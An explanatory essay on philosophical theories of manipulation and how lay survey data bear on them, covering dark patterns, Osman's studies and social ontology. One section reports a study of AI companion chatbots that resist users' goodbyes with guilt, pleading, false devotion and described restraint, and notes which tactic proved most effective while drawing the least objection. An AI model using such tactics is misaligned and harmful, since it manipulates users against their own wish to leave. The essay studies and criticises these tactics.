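# Can ordinary people's criteria for manipulation revise a theory of manipulation?

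## What is a theory of manipulation, and what would it mean to revise one?

Manipulation is a way of influencing people. Philosophers usually contrast it with rational persuasion, which works by giving reasons, and with coercion, which works by force or serious threat. People accuse parents, partners, advertisers, politicians and software companies of manipulation. A theory of manipulation is an account of which influences are manipulative and what makes them so. Philosophers have proposed several theories but have not settled on one.

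Suppose a customer wants to cancel a subscription that took one click to start. Cancelling takes six screens, each with another offer to decline, and then a call to an office that opens only on weekday mornings. She knows the company is wearing her down, but she gives up anyway. The philosopher Michael Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, holds that this design pattern, known as a "roach motel", manipulates customers even when they are fully aware of it. Someone else might reply that the company is a nuisance but not a manipulator, because manipulation requires a trick that the victim fails to notice.

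These two people disagree about a criterion, a feature used to class an influence as manipulative. If a survey found that nearly everyone sided with Klenk, would philosophers who think manipulation must be hidden have a reason to give up their theory? Would the survey count for as much if the company, or an AI system it runs, had taught customers what to regard as fair persuasion? Klenk raises a version of the second question and answers that designers and regulators should not entirely revise their theory in response. Both questions are about how much authority lay criteria have. Lay criteria are the features that people without philosophical training use, knowingly or not, when they call an influence manipulative. Their authority depends partly on what the existing theories contain and on what a revision would change.

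### Which influences are manipulative, and when manipulation is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) separates two questions that are easy to confuse. The identification question is which influences are manipulative. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong and, if not, when and why it is.

One of the entry's examples shows that the identification question is separate from the evaluation question. An FBI interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. His behavior seems both clearly manipulative and justified. A person who says "there is nothing wrong with that" has therefore answered the evaluation question but may not have answered the identification question. So it is a mistake to treat lay approval of a tactic as evidence that the tactic is not manipulation.

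The questions do constrain each other. If a theorist defines manipulation as every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and adds that manipulation is absolutely wrong, then nobody may ever influence anyone except by rational persuasion. Few people would accept that, so the theorist must give up one of the two claims. Most philosophers avoid trying to settle both questions at once by defining manipulation as wrongful influence. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, report an argument by Allen Wood that explains why: when someone asks what is wrong with social media, "it is manipulative" is an informative answer, and it would lose much of its force if "manipulative" already meant "wrong".

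### Five criteria

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, she plans to do another, and his reasons have failed to persuade her. The entry lists ten tactics he might try next, including charming her, making her feel guilty, nagging her, making her doubt her own judgment, and threatening to sulk. Each could reasonably be called manipulation, and theorists have looked for the feature that such tactics share.

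Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) argue in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is at its core hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Klenk points out in *(Online) Manipulation* that, on this view, a manipulator has strictly speaking succeeded only if the target remains unaware. The criterion fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while he drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife. It does not fit peer pressure, nagging or guilt trips, which the target can hardly fail to notice, or the customer who knows why cancelling is so tiring. Some theorists have answered that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone does not hide that either.

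A second idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine, because the message would change what someone buys without entering into their deliberation. If "bypass" means avoiding deliberation altogether, the criterion excludes all of Irving's tactics, since Tonya deliberates throughout. If it covers any influence that is not rational, the criterion includes a job applicant dressing up for an interview and graphic warnings that tell smokers nothing new. Even this looser reading does not cover a case that Jongepier and Klenk take from Moti Gorin. A politician who cares nothing for the environment finds that voters do, gives them sound arguments for protecting it and wins office. She seems to have manipulated the voters even though they reasoned well.

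Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) proposed the criterion now known as trickery. On this view, beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. For example, a belief should be true, and an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of the ideals that the manipulator accepts for her, just as lying means saying what the speaker believes to be false. Iago again fits the criterion, as does a scammer who texts a parent while posing as a relative who needs money. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* offers a counterexample in which a husband tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the meal he has cooked. If he means it, she acquires no false belief, her alarm is appropriate, and his threat gives her a real reason to eat. Automated testing of web pages poses a different problem for the criterion. Software tries several designs and keeps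 whichever sells most, which may well be a roach motel even though the site's owner never meant to trick anyone.

The husband's threat is easy to classify if manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version of this account in 1986. In their example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient, who is intimidated but not convinced, agrees to take it. The account doesn't cover Iago, who puts no pressure on Othello. But his case refutes only the view that all manipulation is pressure, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers who treat manipulation as pressure claim only that some of it is.

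Klenk's own criterion is indifference, which he earlier called carelessness or negligence. On the definition he gives in *(Online) Manipulation*, someone acts manipulatively if and only if two conditions hold:

- he aims to get the target to do, think or feel something by a certain method;
- he disregards whether that method reveals to the target any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

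One can test for this by asking what the influencer would have done if his method had not revealed any reasons. A persuader would have looked for another method, while a manipulator would have carried on as long as it worked. The subscription company keeps its six screens because they retain customers, and it would keep them whether or not they showed anyone a reason to stay. The politician with the good arguments also counts as a manipulator by this test, since she chose them to win votes.

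The main problem with the indifference account is that it covers too much. It counts parents as manipulators if they get a small child to bed by whatever works, without trying to explain why sleep is good for her. Klenk accepts this result and suspects that manipulation of that kind is often permissible. He is less comfortable with the implication that generative AI systems might be manipulative by nature, which would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses of them. Jongepier and Klenk also raise the worry that the account is too far removed from the way people ordinarily talk about manipulation. That distance would hardly matter if ordinary talk had no bearing on which theory is right.

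### The method of cases

The objections above all use what philosophers call the method of cases. A theorist proposes conditions meant to be necessary and sufficient for manipulation, so that every manipulative influence meets them and nothing else does. A critic then tests these conditions against a real or imagined case. The conditions are too narrow if they exclude something that is manipulation, and too broad if they include something that is not.

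Klenk uses an example from Anne Barnhill to argue against the hidden influence criterion. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel very guilty. It does, and she cancels. The argument has two premises. If manipulation is hidden influence, the father did not manipulate Janice, because he did everything in the open. But he did manipulate her, so manipulation is not hidden influence.

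The first premise depends on logic and the details of the story. The second is a judgment that nobody derives from a theory, because it is used to test one. Critics of the hidden influence criterion point out that overt guilt trips and peer pressure seem manipulative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people commonly count them as manipulation. So theorists already treat ordinary judgment as evidence, though they usually consult their own and assume that others share it. Surveys replace that assumption with data, which raises a new problem because lay people and philosophers do not always agree.

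A defender of the hidden-influence theory could reply that Janice's father coerced her rather than manipulated her. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver wrote in 1992 that coercion requires incentives so strong that one could not reasonably expect any rational person to resist them. By that standard, the reply is hard to believe, because many adult children go to New York even though their parents worry.

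Klenk thinks it undesirable to rest a case entirely on counterexamples that appeal to intuition, so he adds a more general argument. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation must be hidden, the salesman did not manipulate the buyer. Klenk objects that whether the salesman manipulated would then depend on how alert the buyer was, when it ought to depend on what the salesman did. The remedy for manipulation would also seem to be making victims more alert, and the people who exploit them would escape attention. The argument has some force, but one can answer that the salesman tried and failed to manipulate, much as a liar whom nobody believes has tried and failed to deceive. The argument also still relies on judgment, because it replaces a verdict on one case with a conviction about where responsibility for manipulation lies, and people could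 be asked about that too.

A theory can also correct people's judgments about cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a well-supported theory, if anyone had one, might lead people to revise their judgments about some of Irving's tactics. Judgments about cases are therefore evidence, but a good enough theory can outweigh them.

### Concept, conception and extension

Two people who judge the subscription differently may be disagreeing about several things, and a few terms help to distinguish them. Klenk explains that a concept has a content and an extension. The content is what the concept is about, which for "bachelor" is roughly "unmarried man". The extension is the set of things the concept applies to, in this case all unmarried men. A conception is a particular specification of the content, so two people can share a concept but hold different conceptions of it.

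Two regulators who both want to protect consumers from manipulation might define it differently, one as hidden influence and the other as pressure short of coercion. They share a concept, or they would have nothing to argue about, but their conceptions cover different cases. Only the second regulator's conception covers the roach motel, and only the first's covers a covertly personalized advertisement that puts no pressure on anyone. They will therefore write different rules. The first might require only disclosure, which would not help a customer who already knows that the company is tiring her out.

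People sometimes use the word "manipulation" for different concepts. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues use it more or less as a synonym for "influence", so if they call an honest argument manipulation, they are not contradicting anyone who uses the word to criticize. The folk concept is the one people express when they complain of manipulation in ordinary speech, and a theory can aim to describe it or to improve on it.

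### Four sizes of revision

To say that lay judgments should "revise the theory" is ambiguous, because revisions come in very different sizes.

The smallest revision changes the verdict on one case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, making Tonya feel guilty may not be manipulative if what she plans to do is seriously immoral. Noggle could agree without changing his 1996 definition, since guilt would then be appropriate and Irving would not be leading her into a faulty emotion. An earlier edition of the entry included among its examples doing Tonya a small favor first, so that she feels obliged to comply, but the 2026 edition does not. Removing an example doesn't amount to saying it isn't manipulation, but it shows how the agreed cases can change while the competing definitions stay the same.

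A larger revision adds or drops a criterion. Suppose someone defines manipulation as hidden influence and then accepts that the roach motel is manipulative. Her definition rules that case out, so she has to change the definition, perhaps by adding pressure as an alternative. Joel Rudinow defined manipulation along these lines in 1978, as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. Klenk describes a proposal by Kenton and colleagues (2021), made in work on the alignment of AI language agents, that combines bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. Such lists cover more cases, but they also include the false positives of every criterion that is sufficient by itself, and they don't explain why such different things are all manipulation.

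Noggle tried to avoid that problem in 2020 by replacing trickery with a broader criterion, inducing a mistake, and he developed this account further in 2025. A mistake can be a faulty belief, a faulty emotion, or an akratic choice, which is one that goes against the chooser's own better judgment. On this account, pressure is manipulative when it works by getting people to give in against their better judgment. Whether manipulative pressure always works this way is still disputed. New criteria can also narrow a theory. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Requiring that the influence exploit a weakness could exclude some hidden influences that harm nobody.

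Reweighting changes how much each criterion counts without changing the list of criteria. It makes sense only if manipulation has no strict definition. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and several other features all bear on whether an influence is manipulative, though none is individually necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen (2025) likewise treats manipulation as a cluster concept, with influences lying closer to or further from the clearest examples. His list includes exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lack of transparency and unwanted effects on the target. If a theorist of this kind learned that people care less about secrecy than she had thought, she could give transparency less weight. The roach motel would then count as a clearer case of manipulation, and a harmless hidden nudge as a less clear one. Survey data suit this kind of revision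 well because they, like the weights, come in degrees.

The largest revision replaces the concept. Buss's neutral notion may serve a science of how organisms affect one another better than the folk concept does. Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely. He proposes a legal right against manipulation and argues that an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. Klenk allows for such replacements when he asks what manipulation should be as well as what it is, and he distinguishes conceptions that only have to capture the right cases from conceptions that must also serve moral and practical aims. A new conception of manipulation is not sharply distinct from a new concept under the old name, but a definition on which Iago did not manipulate Othello would surely be a new concept. Surveys can show how far a proposed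 replacement departs from what people now mean by the word, but they can't settle whether a legislature or a science needs it, because that depends on the replacement's purpose.

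## What do ordinary people count as manipulation?

Magda Osman, a psychologist, has asked more than 2,000 people where they suspect manipulation and how much free choice they think it leaves. Other researchers have studied how people react to websites that steer their choices and to chatbots that try to stop them from leaving. The results bear on the philosophers' criteria, but none of these researchers set out to test those criteria, so how much the results show depends on what each researcher asked.

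### Where people suspect manipulation

Osman's 2019 paper *Overstepping the boundaries of free choice* describes three online experiments. In the first, 399 people from Australia, Canada, the UK and the US read a short explanation of the unconscious as something that influences what we do without our being aware of how. They then described a typical situation in which they thought someone had used psychological research on the unconscious to manipulate behavior. Three coders sorted the answers into categories.

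About 45% of participants named marketing, which included advertising and sales. Another 18% named research, such as experiments with placebos. Politics accounted for 6%, media for 5% and therapy, including hypnosis, for 4%. Most of the remaining answers mentioned other settings, such as casinos, dating and police tactics. Only about 1% of participants said that nobody uses psychology in this way.

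Of the 106 people who wrote about advertising, 45% mentioned subliminal messages or something similar. But participants also described tactics that anyone can see: supermarkets that put products at eye level, "buy two, get one free" offers, car dealers who steer customers with well-chosen questions, and politicians who dress and speak in ways that win votes.

The spread of answers did not differ significantly by country, gender, age, education or political affiliation. Osman does report that significantly more men than women gave marketing examples, but her sample contained more men, and the proportions were similar, at 46% of men and 44% of women.

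Osman and fellow psychologist Christos Bechlivanidis later put a similar question to a much more international group, surveying 961 people of 46 nationalities in 27 countries for *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs* (2025). This time each participant described a personal experience in which they suspected unconscious manipulation. Marketing again made up 45% of the examples, followed by research and media with 11% each, politics with 3% and therapy with 2%.

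Participants also rated their experience, and neither their background nor the setting reliably predicted most of the ratings. *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs* takes this to suggest that people nearly everywhere conceive of unconscious manipulation in the same way. The agreement on examples supports the weaker claim that people from many places think of the same industry first. Someone who believes that manipulation must be hidden and someone who believes that it is a kind of pressure could both name advertising, despite their different conceptions.

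### How much free choice people think they keep

For her second and third experiments, Osman selected 16 of the situations that people had described in the first. A group of 198 people from the same four countries rated them, and then another 100 people from the UK did the same. For each situation, participants answered four questions on a scale from 0 to 10:

- how far the method influenced the behavior unconsciously;
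- how far the behavior was the result of free choice;
- how far it resulted from conscious intentions that the person had formed beforehand;
- how far it was under conscious control.

Osman predicted that people who gave a high rating for unconscious influence would give low ratings for free choice and control. She found no such relationship in the second experiment and a weak one in the third.

The setting mattered more. For hypnosis, participants rated free choice about two points lower than unconscious influence in the second experiment and almost three points lower in the third. The gap was slightly smaller for the research examples. For political campaigning, the order reversed. Participants in the second experiment rated free choice 1.2 points higher than unconscious influence, but in the third the difference was only half a point and not statistically significant. The marketing results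 are harder to interpret because Osman contradicts herself about the second experiment. She concludes in her results section that participants rated unconscious influence higher than free choice, but states the opposite in her discussion. The third experiment found no difference for marketing.

Osman offers two explanations for the pattern. People may think that campaigners have less influence on the unconscious than hypnotists do. Or they may insist that they are responsible for choices that matter to them, such as how to vote, but more readily give up that responsibility to a professional they trust.

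*Free will* (Osman, 2023), a later article for a general audience, pools eight studies in which 1,230 people rated situations of this kind, giving more than 14,000 ratings each for free choice and unconscious manipulation. Only 3.7% of the free choice ratings were 0 (no free choice), while 8.4% were 10 (complete free choice). For unconscious manipulation, 3.4% of the ratings were 0 and 9% were 10. In most of the studies, the two ratings were not reliably correlated. The 961 people who described their own experiences also said they had kept some free choice.

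The main finding is that people think manipulation leaves them some freedom, where "some" means any rating from 1 to 10. Only 3.7% of the free choice ratings were 0. That is low, but not very surprising, because people often avoid the ends of a scale and even random answers would have produced only about 9%. Osman herself calls these figures crude indicators. They suggest that few people think manipulation removes choice altogether, but not that people think it leaves choice intact.

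The missing correlation is more surprising. People who saw more manipulation did not reliably see less freedom. Osman suspects that many people think the methods don't work well on them, or that they don't mind manipulation when little is at stake, as with a brand of toothpaste. However, the more vividly people imagined being the target themselves, the more they thought manipulation interfered with their free choice.

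Some of these ratings may also not be judgments about manipulation. Before the second experiment, Osman reworded the situations to make them neutral. One person in the first experiment had written that supermarket displays work by "manipulating people into purchasing particular things". Later participants read only that the displays influence what people buy, and were then asked about unconscious influence. Someone could answer 9 out of 10 without thinking that the supermarket manipulates anyone.

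### Why the setting matters in some studies and not in others

Osman and Bechlivanidis returned to the effect of the setting in *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness*, which covers three studies with 222, 377 and 283 participants. They again supplied the situations, but this time they asked about manipulation without awareness. Participants in the first study, who judged the situations in general, suspected manipulation mostly in research and therapy. In the other two studies, participants considered situations of the same kind that they had experienced themselves, and they suspected manipulation mostly in media and marketing.

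In the study of 961 people, by contrast, the setting did not reliably predict how much free choice participants thought they had kept. The two results are compatible. When researchers supply the situations, everyone has to rate hypnosis, including people who have never met a hypnotist, but hardly anyone mentions it when choosing their own example. Only about 19 participants (2%) named hypnosis and about 29 (3%) named politics, so the study had little chance of detecting how those settings differ from marketing. Participants were also likely to choose an example that struck them as a clear case of manipulation, which would make the ratings more similar across settings.

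An average rating for "marketing" or "therapy" is of little use by itself to a theory of manipulation, because it doesn't show which features of the setting people were responding to. A hypnotist and a supermarket differ in how hidden their methods are, whether the target agreed to them, and whose interests they serve. None of these studies separated such differences.

### Why these studies cannot show that manipulation must be hidden

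Osman asked her participants about influence outside awareness, so their answers don't show that ordinary people think manipulation has to be hidden. They described subliminal advertising and rated how far various methods work unconsciously because that was what she asked about. Similarly, if a researcher asked people for examples of burglary at night, their answers wouldn't show that they think burglary has to happen at night. A customer who knowingly gives in after six cancellation screens might well call that manipulation, but she would have no reason to mention it in answer to Osman's question.

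The examples give a hint about what people mean by "outside awareness". A shopper can see a "buy two, get one free" sign and knows that the shop wants to sell her something, but she may not notice how the offer works on her. Klenk points out that a hidden-influence theory has to specify what must stay hidden, and he mentions three candidates: the outcome the influencer intends, the psychological mechanism, and how someone produced the influence. The shop's offer can count as hidden influence if a hidden mechanism is enough, but not if the shopper must also be unaware of what the shop wants.

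People who report their own experiences of manipulation must have noticed something, if only afterwards. The 961 participants also rated how aware of the manipulation they had been. So they can't have understood "outside awareness" to mean that the target never finds out.

### Websites that people see through

Studies of website design address more directly whether people can notice an influence and still feel manipulated by it. In *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021) surveyed 406 people in the UK about dark patterns, which are designs that steer, deceive or coerce users into decisions they would not otherwise make. Each participant saw ten screens, nine of which contained a dark pattern, for 10 to 40 seconds each. Participants had to say whether they had noticed anything that might influence them. The researchers then explained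 the patterns and asked participants how likely the designs were to influence them and whether they found the designs acceptable, on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

Fifty-nine percent of participants correctly identified the pattern on at least five of the nine screens. Four of the designs show how differently the three measures can behave:

| Design | Fully identified by | "Likely to influence me" (mean) | "Acceptable" (mean) |
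|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel page with messages about high demand | 84% | 0.39 | -0.39 |
| Opt-out button that shames the user | 71% | -0.85 | -0.22 |
| Video service that plays the next episode automatically | 49% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Page that obscures how to delete an account | 16% | 0.36 | -1.17 |

Most participants spotted the hotel messages, yet on average they leaned towards thinking that such messages would influence them. One wrote, about streaming videos or booking accommodation, "I am definitely manipulated, even when I am aware of it". This participant, who was not defending a theory, directly stated that manipulation need not be hidden.

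Other participants wrote as if awareness did protect them. One was not worried because "I know myself well enough to question things and not get manipulated". This makes sense if manipulation has to be hidden, but also if it only has to succeed. In the ratings, people who identified more of the patterns thought themselves slightly less likely to be influenced, but a general awareness that websites influence people made little difference.

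Participants generally rated other people as more open to influence than themselves. On average, they worried about others (0.60) but not about themselves (-0.29). This fits Osman's suspicion that people keep their belief in their own free choice partly by assuming that the methods work on other people.

Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues decided in advance which designs were manipulative and asked participants to rate influence and acceptability, so these ratings don't show whether participants considered the designs manipulative. Participants thought automatic playback was the most likely of all nine designs to influence them, and it was the only one they found acceptable on average. As with the FBI interrogator, their approval doesn't show whether they thought it was not manipulation or thought it was manipulation that they didn't mind.

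Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues review earlier surveys with similar findings. Maier and Harr found that Swedish students found dark patterns annoying but were resigned to them, because they thought the designs were unavoidable and that free services made up for them. In another survey, English and Mandarin speakers had a general impression that digital products manipulate them. They could point to what made them suspicious but had no specific vocabulary for it. So people may apply criteria for manipulation that they could not state if asked for a definition.

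### Chatbots that don't want to say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, asked people more directly about manipulation. AI companions are chatbots that companies market as friends or romantic partners. The researchers sent 1,200 goodbyes to six of these apps and classified the replies. In five of the apps, 37% of the replies used at least one tactic the researchers considered emotionally manipulative. The sixth, a wellness app, used none.

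They then tested whether other people agreed. In an experiment with 1,137 US adults, each participant imagined using a companion app and read a short exchange in which the user says that he or she is about to leave. One group read a neutral reply: "Okay. That's all for now." Each of the other five groups read a reply that used one of the tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?");
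- pleading ("I exist solely for you, remember?");
- demanding an answer before the user goes;
- hinting at something the user will miss ("before you go, I want to say one more thing");
- describing physical restraint, with the chatbot grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go.

Participants rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral reply. De Freitas and colleagues had not committed to this comparison in advance (preregistered it), but chance is an unlikely explanation for the differences (p < .001 for each). Because the result is only relative to a neutral reply, it doesn't show that most people would call each tactic manipulation.

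The tactics differed much more in how strongly people objected to them. On a scale with a midpoint of 50, participants' intention to stop using the app averaged 74 after the restraint message, 70 after the plea, 46 after the neutral reply and 43 after the hint at "one more thing". The hint did not differ significantly from the neutral reply on any of the four measures of backlash, which also included complaining to others and thinking the company deserved a lawsuit.

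Participants in the study by De Freitas and colleagues rated the friendly message as more manipulative than the neutral reply. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the friendly tone may obscure how manipulative such a message is, but a simpler reading is that participants noticed the manipulation and were not much bothered by it. If so, complaints and cancellations are a poor guide to what people count as manipulation, because they leave out the manipulation that people tolerate.

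The tolerated message was also the most effective one. In an earlier experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. Those who received the hint sent another 3.6 messages on average, compared with 0.2 in the control group. Curiosity explained part of this effect, but enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after one of the five tactics. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Some participants later discussed the experiment on Reddit, where they called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive", and one compared it to a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left her. Klenk's example of the husband who threatens to hurt himself over an uneaten meal is evidently similar to cases that people think of themselves.

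### How the findings bear on the criteria

Osman's studies do not support the hidden-influence criterion, because she built secrecy into the question, and the other studies count somewhat against it. Users can see both the chatbot's plea and the hotel's message about high demand. A defender can answer that the user sees the message but not its purpose, which is to keep her on the app or hurry her into booking. This reply works less well for the participant who felt manipulated by booking sites while aware of it. The evidence against the criterion is still thin, because it rests on a few comments and on ratings by people who were not asked what they thought the chatbot was hiding.

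Osman's findings on free choice bear on the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. She cites a study by Monroe and Malle (2010) in which 65% of students explained free will as making a decision or choice. If her own participants understood "free choice" the same way, most of them thought the target still made a decision, which counts against the view that manipulation avoids deliberation altogether. It doesn't count against the looser view that manipulation is any influence that isn't rational, because a person can freely make a decision for bad reasons.

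Pressure is better treated as one form of manipulation than as its definition. Participants rated the plea and the demand for an answer, which both press the user to stay, as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. But they also rated the hint at "one more thing" as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, and it exerts hardly any pressure. They rated the restraint message as manipulative too, although grabbing someone's arm is normally coercion. They may not distinguish coercion from manipulation as philosophers do, or they may have reasoned that a chatbot can't physically grab anyone and can only play on the user's feelings.

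Trickery could explain many of the same ratings. A chatbot's claim to exist solely for one user is false, and guilt about leaving it would arguably be a faulty emotion. Because the plea combines pressure with a falsehood, we can't tell from the ratings which one people were responding to. The ratings would also fit a cluster account like Ackerman's or Cohen's.

The indifference criterion has hardly been tested. Some of Osman's participants mentioned motives, such as a dealership's wish to make more money, but a dealer who wants to make a sale can still give the buyer good reasons. To test the criterion, researchers would have to keep the message the same and vary why the influencer chose it. One group might read that the chatbot says "one more thing" to introduce something the user needs to know, and another that the company chose the line because it keeps people online, whether or not anything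 useful follows. If people called only the second case manipulative, Klenk's theory would be closer to ordinary judgment than its critics suppose.

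## In what ways could manipulation depend on what people believe?

Suppose a survey found that nearly everyone uses the indifference criterion. Their agreement might be evidence that the criterion is right, or it might make the criterion right. Agreement does determine what counts as money. Dollar bills are money because people accept them as money, so a theorist who claimed that everyone was wrong about this would be mistaken.

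Belief-dependence is the thesis that people's beliefs about the criteria for manipulation fix what those criteria are, as they do for money. Klenk presumes that manipulation is socially constructed, but only in the sense that it would not exist without people and their social structures. He leaves open whether its criteria depend entirely on what people think, though he sees strong reasons to doubt that they do. If they did, nobody could sensibly ask whether the public was right about manipulation, only what the public believed.

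### Two weaker claims

Belief-dependence is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that manipulation would not exist without people and social relations. The weaker claim is obviously true, but little follows from it about the criteria for manipulation. Insomnia would not exist without minds either, yet a man who lies awake until four every morning has insomnia, whatever he and his neighbors believe insomnia to be. In *Realism and Human Kinds*, the philosopher Amie Thomasson (2003) makes a similar point about mental states in general. They depend on minds, but many philosophers distinguish them by their causes and effects, which everyone could be wrong about.

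The other weaker claim is that whether a particular act is manipulative can depend on what the two people involved believe. Most theories of manipulation imply this. It matters what the target is aware of if manipulation is hidden influence, and what the influencer thinks is true if it is trickery. For example, what Iago tells Othello is manipulative partly because Iago knows that Othello's wife is faithful. An honest friend who suspected her could have voiced some of the same suspicions without manipulating anyone.

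But these are beliefs about Othello's wife, not about manipulation. Lying works the same way. A car dealer who says a car has never been in an accident, while believing that it has, is lying even if he and all his colleagues think "lying" only covers false statements made in court.

Some theories of intention would connect the two kinds of belief more closely. Jongepier and Klenk cite Marcia Baron's example of someone who apologizes for manipulating a friend but adds that he didn't realize he was doing it. The apology sounds odd if manipulation has to be intentional. If the manipulator must specifically intend to manipulate, he needs some idea of what manipulation is. But a theorist can instead require a different intention, such as the intention to get someone to violate a norm for beliefs or emotions. Kate Manne allows that people can manipulate unwittingly. Janice's father, who made her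 feel so guilty that she cancelled her trip to New York, would probably say that he was only telling her how he felt.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* distinguishes the conditions for belonging to a social category from whatever sets those conditions up. Beliefs can play either role without playing the other. Whether something is a dollar bill depends on who issued it, but people's acceptance set up that condition. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, but it doesn't follow that anyone's opinion about lying set up that condition. Belief-dependence is a claim about what sets up the conditions for manipulation, so examples in which the manipulator's or the target's state of mind matters can't establish it.

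### Constructed ideas and constructed things

The phrase "socially constructed" adds to the confusion. Klenk takes it from the philosopher Ian Hacking. In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), Hacking argues that people who call something socially constructed usually mean that it need not have existed, or need not be as it is. They have a reason to say so only when others take the thing for granted. Hacking says this is why nobody writes books on the social construction of banks or dollar bills, since everyone already knows that those are products of history.

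Hacking also asks whether people are talking about a thing or the idea of it. One of his examples is a book on the social construction of women refugees in Canada. Its subject is the classification "woman refugee", which legislators, lawyers, social workers and the women themselves helped to create, rather than the obvious fact that war and persecution make women flee.

The idea of manipulation may be a construction of this kind. Perhaps English speakers group guilt trips with subliminal advertising only because of accidents of history, and another culture would have grouped them differently. But that wouldn't mean a particular guilt trip starts or stops being manipulative when people change their minds about it.

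Ideas can also change the people they describe. Hacking observes that a woman who must count as a refugee to stay in Canada learns which characteristics she has to establish, and that this can affect how she sees herself. Similarly, if salespeople learned that the public objects only to hidden influence, they might switch to tactics that customers can see. Beliefs about manipulation would then have changed how people sell things without settling whether the new tactics are manipulative.

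### Money

John Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) concerns a stronger kind of dependence. According to Muhammad Ali Khalidi's *Three Kinds of Social Kinds* (2015), Searle asks how it can be an objective fact that a particular coin is money when money, marriages and governments exist only because people believe in them. His answer is that people collectively accept rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, bills from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing count as money in the United States. The rule gives the paper a function that it could not perform through its physical properties alone. It also covers bills that nobody has thought about, such as a ten-dollar bill that falls from the printing press through a crack in the floor.

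Thomasson turns this idea into a principle about institutional kinds, such as money or presidents. Where K is such a kind, a thing x is a K if and only if there is a set of conditions C such that:

- people collectively accept that anything that meets C is a K;
- x meets C.

It follows that a community cannot be wrong about the conditions it accepts as sufficient for being a K. If Americans accept that coming from the Bureau is enough to make a bill money, nobody can discover that it isn't enough. Nor can the community be completely ignorant about money, because if it accepted no conditions for being money, it would have no money.

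This protection from error doesn't extend to beliefs about what is necessary for being a K, or about where an institution gets its authority. A people may think that God appointed their king when he is king only because they accept him. The protection also applies only to the community whose acceptance sustains the institution, so an anthropologist can be entirely wrong about another society's money.

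If manipulation were an institutional kind, a community that accepted guilt trips as manipulation could not be wrong about them. Its members could still be wrong that manipulation must be hidden, because that belief concerns a necessary condition. If they also accepted open guilt trips as manipulation, the belief would be false by their own standards. So even if manipulation depended on what people believe, researchers could not vindicate the hidden-influence theory just by asking people whether manipulation has to be hidden. They would also need to find out which cases people accept as manipulation.

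### Recession

Recessions also depend on beliefs, because people could not trade, lend or hire as they do without beliefs about money and contracts. But a recession doesn't require beliefs about recessions, so a country could go through one before anybody had the concept. Khalidi notes that whether a period is a recession depends on such things as demand, trade, industrial activity and unemployment.

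Thomasson's *Social Entities* describes recessions as generated rather than constructed, meaning that they are by-products of other things people do. Gender bias in an economy can arise in the same way. Each hiring or promotion decision follows rules that people accept, but together the decisions may form a biased pattern that nobody intended or noticed. Everyone can be wrong about facts like these. A country can be in recession even if all its politicians deny it.

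Searle later acknowledged that recessions don't depend on beliefs about recessions, but he called them "systematic fallouts" of institutions that do depend on acceptance. Khalidi replies that Searle doesn't justify this as a general claim.

Khalidi sorts social kinds by asking whether a kind's existence depends on people's attitudes towards it, and whether each instance of the kind depends on people regarding it as an instance.

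| Kind depends on attitudes towards it? | Each instance depends on attitudes towards it? | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Recession, racism |
| Yes | No | Money, war |
| Yes | Yes | Permanent resident, prime minister |

Of these examples, permanent resident status depends most on convention. If officials wrongly believe that an applicant has a criminal record, their belief usually still decides her status. Legislators could require permanent residents to swim 100 meters underwater. All permanent residents would then be able to do so, but, as Khalidi says, sociologists would not get funding to study the connection.

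### Where manipulation falls

An act can be manipulative without anyone regarding it as manipulative. People sometimes realize years later that a friend was manipulating them, and they think they have discovered something that was already true. A whole group can also be wrong about what it is doing. Searle imagines a cocktail party in Paris that gets so out of hand that it has a higher casualty rate than the Battle of Austerlitz. He says it is not a war, because nobody thinks of it as one. Khalidi answers that even if everyone there insists it was a party, a judge might correctly conclude that it was a brawl. Similarly, a sales team might sincerely describe its manipulative calls as customer care.

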